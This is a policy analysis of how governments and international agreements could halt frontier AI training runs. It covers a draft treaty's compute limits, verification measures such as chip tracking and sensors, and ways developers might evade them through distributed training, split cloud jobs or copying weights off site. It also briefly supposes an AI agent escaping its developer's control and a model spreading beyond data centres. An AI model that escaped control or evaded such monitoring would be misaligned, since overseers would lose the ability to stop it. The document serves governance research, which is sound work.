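Bessent went further on television the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither government put this into a written statement after the summit, according to Voice of America. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would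 work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House's written account of a meeting between Biden and Xi recorded a similar understanding about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Either government could easily deny a promise recorded only in one official's interview. The promise also concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not limit training even if both countries kept it.

The incident channel may still be useful for some events. If an AI agent from an American company escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese networks, the US government would have a strong reason to tell China that the attack was not deliberate, because China might otherwise retaliate. One of Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue is to reduce misunderstandings. A government would have less reason to report an incident that stayed inside a data centre, because doing so would reveal a weakness, and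 perhaps a technical advance, to the country's main rival, which could offer little help in return. Governments would therefore probably use the channel for incidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session of the AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade talks, which may make the dialogue particularly exposed to disputes on other subjects. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability between the countries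 more durable.

### Declaring an emergency and advising a pause

WHO's Director-General can declare a global emergency over a disease, but no official can do so over AI. The nearest equivalent applies only in the EU, where Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can decide not to act on the alert. If it does act, it must first inform a board of the member states' representatives.

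Unlike members of WHO's Emergency Committee, the panel's members can raise the alarm without waiting for an official to ask their opinion. That could have helped in 2014, when WHO's leaders put off convening a committee on Ebola. But an alert goes to the Commission, not the public, so it would put less pressure on a developer than a PHEIC puts on a country.

Any government can recommend a pause. When Axios asked Bessent about AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." His advice was informal and had no procedure behind it. Trump, however, had resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up, as Sedensky's report notes.

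### Orders to stop training

#### The European Commission

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and examine its source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores any of these demands, which the Act calls "requests", faces the 3% fine.

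It is unclear whether the Commission could use these powers to suspend a training run, which the Act does not mention. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's life begins with its main training run, and a demand to reduce risk could arguably include a pause. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act also excludes models developed solely for military purposes, and a company that kept a model for its own use could argue that the rules did not apply. If the Commission tried to suspend a run, the developer would probably sue, and the run could easily finish before the courts decided.

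Withdrawing a finished model is a poor substitute for stopping its training. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to other governments that no copies remained. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but people could still use it elsewhere or use it to build a more dangerous successor.

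#### Data protection authorities

Some of the closest precedents for halting training come from privacy law. In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its model Grok on Europeans' posts. Within days, X agreed to suspend this use of the data. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data for AI training and set a fine for each day Meta disobeyed. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to give users more information and a way to object.

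These cases show that a regulator can act fast against a training practice, even when the company is foreign. But they are weak precedents for a halt order, because neither regulator stopped a whole training run and both companies could continue with other data. The legal question was whether users had agreed to the processing, so the regulators would have had no reason to act against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

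#### The United States

No federal law specifically empowers the government to suspend a training run. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a developer continued despite safety concerns. He did not identify a legal basis for intervening. A president might try to use emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. No president has used either to stop a training run, so a developer would have a fair chance of persuading a court to block such an order.

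California nearly created a clearer power in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping training, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and mainly kept the duties to publish and report. California's politicians made much the same choice as the governments that negotiated the IHR.

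Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and a president who opposes slowing AI development could veto it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

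#### China

China's published rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so on paper Chinese regulators have the same gap as the Commission. In practice, the government probably has more power to stop a domestic developer than any Western government does. In November 2020, for instance, regulators forced the financial company Ant Group to call off what would have been the world's largest share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. A foreign government could not rely on this power, because Chinese officials would decide in private whether to use it.

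### Voluntary restraint

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

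The original text had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
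- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The company also chooses and presumably pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. None of the deadlines requires a company to report an incident or pause a run. The accord could matter more later, because outside auditors with regular access to developers would know things that no government official now knows. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

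#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic provides the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a training run. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but continued smaller-scale research.

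The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that could be badly wrong, but one would expect a small effect when a single company waits while its competitors carry on and its own researchers keep working. This strongly supports the argument that a halt has to cover several developers at once.

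The delay shows that a leading company can postpone a very valuable training run without collapsing. It is weaker evidence that a company would obey an outsider, because Anthropic itself chose the date, the length and the exceptions. Anthropic also delayed a run that had not yet started, which presumably costs much less than interrupting one and leaving thousands of chips idle.

#### OpenAI's proposed limits

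On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words (strictly, fragments of words) in a passage of length N the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

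perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

The suggestion would make it easier to stop a run in progress. In the main stage of training, a developer adjusts the weights to reduce the logarithm of this quantity, so engineers already watch it continuously. They could see a model approaching an agreed limit and stop training before the model reached it. Most tests of dangerous abilities are slower and work best on a finished model.

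Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, so the model can become much better at programming or hacking without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous.

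Kaplan's objections seem right, and they apply in part to the compute thresholds in existing laws, which also measure danger only indirectly. But they do not rule out using perplexity as one measure among several. A bigger gap in OpenAI's proposal is the need for someone other than the developer to check the figures and decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The auditors the companies have promised to hire by the end of December could check the figures, if their contracts allowed it. But an auditor would find it hard to tell a developer to stop if the developer could dismiss them.

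## How proposed agreements would halt a training run

The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire could discover a dangerous training run but could not stop it. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would give an international body the power to do so. No government has adopted the treaty, but its fifteen articles specify many details that vaguer proposals leave open. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

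### Who would decide

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

The two governments would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and act by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the daily work. Its head would have one emergency power, to change the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The limits would be binding, unlike WHO's temporary recommendations, which also lapse.

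Other members would have little say, since the council could amend the treaty by its own consensus, without the opt-out that the IHR give every State Party.

### Limits on training

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much, so the treaty would end frontier training on the day it took effect. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Governments can't withdraw the many models whose weights are already public, but they could still prevent large modifications to them.

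A developer would need permission for a training run that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would have to show the technical body its code and data and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

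Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their proposal therefore limits compute instead, much as a 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

If monitoring of a permitted run revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could order a pause until it judged the run safe. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including this one. This would let either government keep its own developer's run going, even though either could prevent a monitored run from starting by withholding its inspector's approval. The draft would be stronger if a pause lasted until both governments agreed to lift it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly reversed the default to get around vetoes in the Security Council.

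### Chips and researchers

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility and give the technical body a register of these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies could keep their chips but would have to accept inspectors and get approval to move chips elsewhere. Inspectors would also watch the factories that make AI chips. Countries outside the coalition generally could not buy these chips, which gives them a reason to join.

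The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or let developers spread training over many small sites. Without these restrictions, better methods would soon make the compute limits useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

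*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such limits when companies are still allowed to run their existing models. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. Both facts make checking easier, but AI systems are likely to take over much of the research, and interviews with researchers would then reveal much less.

### From diplomacy to force

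A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. The OPCW's rules allow up to 108 hours to do this after inspectors arrive.

The draft's inspection rules are weaker than those of the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it. Inspections under the draft need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the technical body's data, which both would receive in full.

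If the council found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, a single member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would need credible evidence, but not the council's prior approval. It would have to explain itself publicly, and the council would review the action afterwards.

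The draft therefore makes it procedurally easier to bomb a data centre than to inspect one. Scher and colleagues are explicit about force because they think deterrence depends on it, and they would require any attack to stop once the threat was gone. They cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. They also cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, though Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

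### How long inspectors have

The time a cluster needs to reach a limit depends on its size and speed:

total FLOP = N × s × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, s is the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that maximum they achieve in practice, and t is the time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 1.98×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on the 8-bit numbers that developers can use to speed up training. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

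16 × 1.98×10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a day

A cluster of 16 chips reaches 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, which is one reason the draft leaves clusters of up to that size unmonitored. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a run the size of Grok 4's.

| H100 chips | To 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (permission needed) | To 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (banned) | To 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) |
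|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 700,000 | 14 seconds | 24 minutes | 8 days |

Halving the utilisation doubles all the times in the table. The last row matches the computing power of Amazon's site at New Carlisle, where a training run could break the ban in less than half an hour. At a site like that, only monitoring that is already in place can catch a breach in time.

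Hidden clusters are slower but harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding a site to be quite difficult below 100. The draft's procedure takes up to six days, five for an explanation and one for access, plus the council's deliberation time. Inspectors might therefore reach a 1,000-chip cluster before it broke the ban if someone noticed it in the first few days, but they would be too late for a 10,000-chip cluster.

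Stopping a run after it breaches the limit would not necessarily be disastrous. The limit is so far below the frontier that the 10,000-chip cluster would need about another 19 months to match Grok 4's training run. That would give inspectors time to respond, provided that new training methods don't let the cluster reach frontier capabilities sooner.

That time shrinks if countries keep adding chips during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rivals who can each cheat in secret. Cooperation can continue while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As compute grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to react. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is a good reason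 to limit chip production as well as training, as the draft would allow the council to do.

### Carrying out a halt order

#### Finding the data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few factories make advanced chips, whereas a developer could divide a training run among many inconspicuous sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

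Future chips might report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. Someone who extracted the chip's secret identifying key could fake the responses from another location. Barnett and colleagues gave shipment tracking and periodic inspections their highest grade for technological readiness, and location reporting by chips their lowest. No method deals easily with smuggled chips or with military sites that a government will not open.

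#### Identifying the workload

The racks in a data centre look the same to inspectors whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for inspectors to check both that an operator's declarations are true and that the operator hasn't left anything out.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
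|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Owners may be able to hack current chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements show how much computing took place | Needs trusted computers to check the results |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
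| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected sites | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

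Several of these methods can help inspectors account for all of an operator's computing. The operator declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to check that the results match. If the declared jobs account for all the computing that the sensors detected, none of it went to a secret training run. The operator might defeat this check with fake jobs designed to pass it. The inspectors also need a data centre that both sides trust to repeat the jobs without leaking secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

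A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs require chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users in text requires very little. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips, but only a slow link to anything outside the group. They would not need to see any code, and the method would require only minor changes to existing technology. It becomes less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

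Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect thousands of chips running for several months. By the formula above, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold for the draft's ban. Even if all six methods worked as intended, they could miss smaller breaches of the draft.

#### Reaching the operator

The draft makes each government responsible for stopping forbidden runs on its territory, so a halt order binds a company only through national law. At a rented data centre, the order could be directed at the owner of the chips or at the customer using them, because the owner may not know what the customer is using them for. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report one would be evidence of complicity.

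The evidence will often be ambiguous. The paper suggests responses ranging from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary pause of the whole cluster and partial penalties. For a training run in progress, it would make sense to pause earlier in this sequence, because a pause only delays the developer, whereas the run may finish before an investigation that lets it continue.

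#### Stopping the chips

Once an inspector is on site, stopping the chips is the easiest step. An operator can cut the power, and inspectors can confirm that the machines are off. The draft also discusses remote switches that would let the council disable chips if it could not verify how a country was using them. Baker and colleagues are cautious about any device used both to monitor and to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A remote switch would also be an attractive target for hackers.

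Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down a model confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had escaped and spread to personal computers. They suggest researching measures such as switching off parts of the electricity grid.

#### Securing the saved model

A frontier run spreads many copies of the weights across its hardware and saves more during training, so it is hard to prove that no copies remain. According to Barnett, even a tamper-proof log of the run could not rule out that the developer had extracted the weights by measuring signals that leak from the hardware.

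Copies of the weights can also leave a site quickly, since a connection of 25 gigabits per second can transmit a terabyte in a little over five minutes. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a site during the wait of up to 24 hours for a challenge inspection, but the provision does not mention data connections. A halt order would therefore need to cut the site off from outside networks by the time the operator learned of it. Scher and Thiergart recommend strong security that prevents weights from leaving, which governments would have to install before any emergency.

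#### Checking that the work has not moved

A developer with a saved copy of the model could continue training it on other chips, so inspectors would need to look for unexplained computing at every other declared site and compare the chips there with the register. Insiders may be the best source of information about violations. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped them from reporting violations, and would offer them and their families asylum.

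The developer could also divide the work among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting financial transactions to evade rules against money laundering. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), cloud companies might notice the pattern in the volume and destination of their customers' data, but this would be hard unless they shared information. The paper gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose separate groups of chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers could make the pattern fainter by lengthening the interval.

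### Whether compute limits can last

The draft's 16-chip limit looks less secure if a developer can link many clusters of that size. Twenty-four clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month, and their chips would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices. Matching Grok 4's training run within a year would take about 1,000 clusters and $500 million. Slow connections would increase both figures, but a wealthy state could still afford them.

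*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this method of evasion under harsh conditions, with at most 16 H100s and an ordinary household internet connection at each site, while the authorities search for the operation using satellites, power and water records, and physical inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all computing. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical argument, and warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

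Barnett proposes tightening the rules as methods improve. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the 16-chip limit, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The draft already includes a memory cap and a ban on research into distributed training. These measures would make evasion more expensive, but each time governments lower the chip limit, they put more ordinary computer owners under surveillance.

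Algorithmic progress creates the same pressure. The slowest rate that Barnett cites is a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given ability. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. At the fastest rate, a single chip would exceed the limit within a year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold on its own.

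Scher and colleagues reply that this is why the treaty must restrict research. They admit that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea", and that other approaches to AI might need far less compute. Baker and colleagues expect less from verification. They doubt that it can indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading, and would use it to monitor the newest models while governments prepare defences. Their position is easier to believe, because a ban on research has to work everywhere for decades, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to break it.

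### Abuse of the power to halt

A body that can inspect every large data centre could steal trade secrets, and a government that tracks AI researchers could use the same methods against dissidents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these risks but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, one to ten people could control the most powerful technology. They would limit abuse through a narrow mandate, transparency and control by more than one country.

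The comparison depends on whether superintelligence is near, which many governments doubt. It also addresses the concentration of power in a company better than in the council. Two governments would fund the body and hold vetoes over everyone else's training runs.

Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards. Inspectors could use sealed computers that test a model and report only whether it passed, so that nobody sees the weights. Verification could also exempt small-scale computing, which would protect privacy but be incompatible with a limit of 16 chips.

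### Other designs

The draft borrows much from the IAEA, including its governing board, declared facilities and permanent cameras. Under a looser design, national regulators would carry out inspections and share their findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the draft cites this as a precedent for monitoring private data centres. Governments would accept domestic inspectors more readily than foreign ones, but a rival would have little reason to believe the domestic inspectors' reports.

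Barnett and colleagues compare several other plans. *A Narrow Path* combines national licences for large runs with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage a rival's dangerous project. Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify that production had stopped because chip factories are few, large and fragile. But this plan would be of little use in an emergency because it would not stop a run on existing chips.

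### How an agreement would end

The draft has no end date. Its restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and experts broadly agreed that their methods worked. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that these terms go beyond past treaties. The United States seems very unlikely to accept them.

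*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier agreements or treaty systems could end, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies what success would look like such that the agreement could end. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied country may leave, and countries have used these withdrawal clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

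It is difficult to write a better rule for when the limits should end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final years preparing to race. If lifting the limits required an absence of AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep them would have a reason to cause an incident. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

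Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that has begun to build one.

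Five years is much easier for a government to promise than several decades. But other members would get only four months' warning if one of them defected. A country that left with 100,000 H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in another two months.

### The argument for acting early

Barnett argues that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, whether or not they decide to use it. Some obstacles can be reversed, such as the influence of AI companies or a government's refusal to admit inspectors, but others are almost impossible to undo, such as better training methods and the public release of a dangerous model. Governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Barnett therefore wants them to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries, and develop monitoring technology now, while the cost is relatively small.

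Most of these proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favour a halt. But Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, also conclude that the technical methods need much more development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that building chips a state could not secretly tamper with would take two to five years. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall by a factor of 9 to 243 in that time. Governments that started this work only after agreeing to a halt would probably have to choose between relying on checks they did not trust and switching off their chips.

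## Where the comparison between outbreaks and AI training holds and fails

Governments rewrote WHO's rules after SARS and again after COVID-19, and both times they kept the power to give orders for themselves. Concluding from this that they would also refuse to let an international body halt AI training requires three assumptions: that states did refuse to give WHO the power to give orders, that they refused because they will not take orders from an outsider, and that they would object to a halt order for the same reason.

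### Why states refused

The record mostly supports the premise that states refused to take orders from WHO. But some developing countries proposed making WHO's recommendations binding, so not every government objected, at least if richer countries had to obey too.

The premise about governments' reasons is weaker. Governments have accepted outside authority in other fields, which they would not have done if they objected to all of it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up the right to refuse a challenge inspection. Barnett points to the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. By joining the United Nations, almost every state has accepted that the Security Council can give it binding orders, although the five permanent members can veto any order aimed at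 them.

These cases suggest a narrower rule, that powerful states will let inspectors in if they can inspect their rivals in return, but will accept binding orders only if they can block them. If so, they would be more willing to accept verification of an AI agreement than WHO's record suggests, but no more willing to accept orders to halt training.

How much a government fears the danger also affects how much it will concede. Finke argues that states accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at at least one in three. Governments that came to fear an AI system as Kennedy feared nuclear war might concede more than they conceded to WHO.

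They may not feel that fear until after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a failure, as nuclear safety norms followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986. WHO's history only partly fits this pattern, because COVID-19 killed far more people than SARS but changed the IHR much less. Waiting for a disaster would also be a poor plan if the first one could do irreversible harm.

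Whether a halt order would provoke the same objection depends on how closely a training run resembles an outbreak.

| Feature | Outbreak | Training run | A halt is |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm crosses borders | Infected travellers | Misuse, theft or escape of the model | Similar |
| Who knows first | Local doctors and officials | The developer | Similar |
| Early evidence | Incomplete | Incomplete and often secret | Harder |
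| Value to the host country | None | Very high | Harder |
| If other countries do nothing | Control still helps at home | A halt may cost the lead | Harder |
| States that must comply | Nearly all | A few, including the strongest | Easier to negotiate, harder to enforce |
| Visibility | Hidden until people fall ill | Large sites that use a lot of power | Easier |
| Cause | Nobody decides to start it | A developer decides to start it | Easier |

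### What makes a halt harder to accept

A government facing an outbreak wants it to end and gains nothing from the virus, even if it hides the outbreak or rejects WHO's advice. But a government with a leading AI developer may badly want the model that an international body is trying to stop. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and the public to resist it more as people come to depend on AI at work and at home. A halt would therefore probably become politically harder over time.

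Even so, governments sometimes act against their own leading companies. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems already had the vulnerability behind the concern. The article treats this as a reason to control dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. But the order came from the company's own government and applied to finished models rather than a training run, so the case shows little about how the United States would respond to a foreign order to halt training.

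The states that would have to obey are also the hardest to pressure. WHO could embarrass Tanzania in 2019, but an AI body's most important orders would go to the United States and China. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that making AI rules verifiable would currently require politically untenable sacrifices from both. Barnett agrees that their leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but thinks they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. The START treaties make that plausible, though the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first only after decades of facing each other's missiles.

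Rivals' behaviour matters much more in AI training than in outbreaks. Containing an outbreak saves lives at home even if neighbouring countries do nothing, whereas a country that halts a training run alone may lose its lead and remain exposed to whatever its rivals build. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a seven-month halt by the United States alone could erase its lead.

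A joint halt would preserve that lead, which could give China a reason to refuse. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, is a discouraging precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is one of 43 reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would be.

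### Danger that experts dispute

During an outbreak, officials can count the dead and laboratories can identify the virus. Experts may still disagree about how far it will spread, as WHO's Emergency Committee did in January 2020, but the evidence usually resolves the disagreement within weeks. A model in training may have harmed nobody, so the case for stopping it would depend on what it might do later.

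A recent assessment shows how hard this is to judge, even with good access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain what it meant.

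Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Publishing a virus's genome helps other countries build tests, but publishing evidence that a model is dangerous may show others how to build such a model. An AI body might therefore have to ask governments to accept a very expensive halt based on evidence it could not show them.

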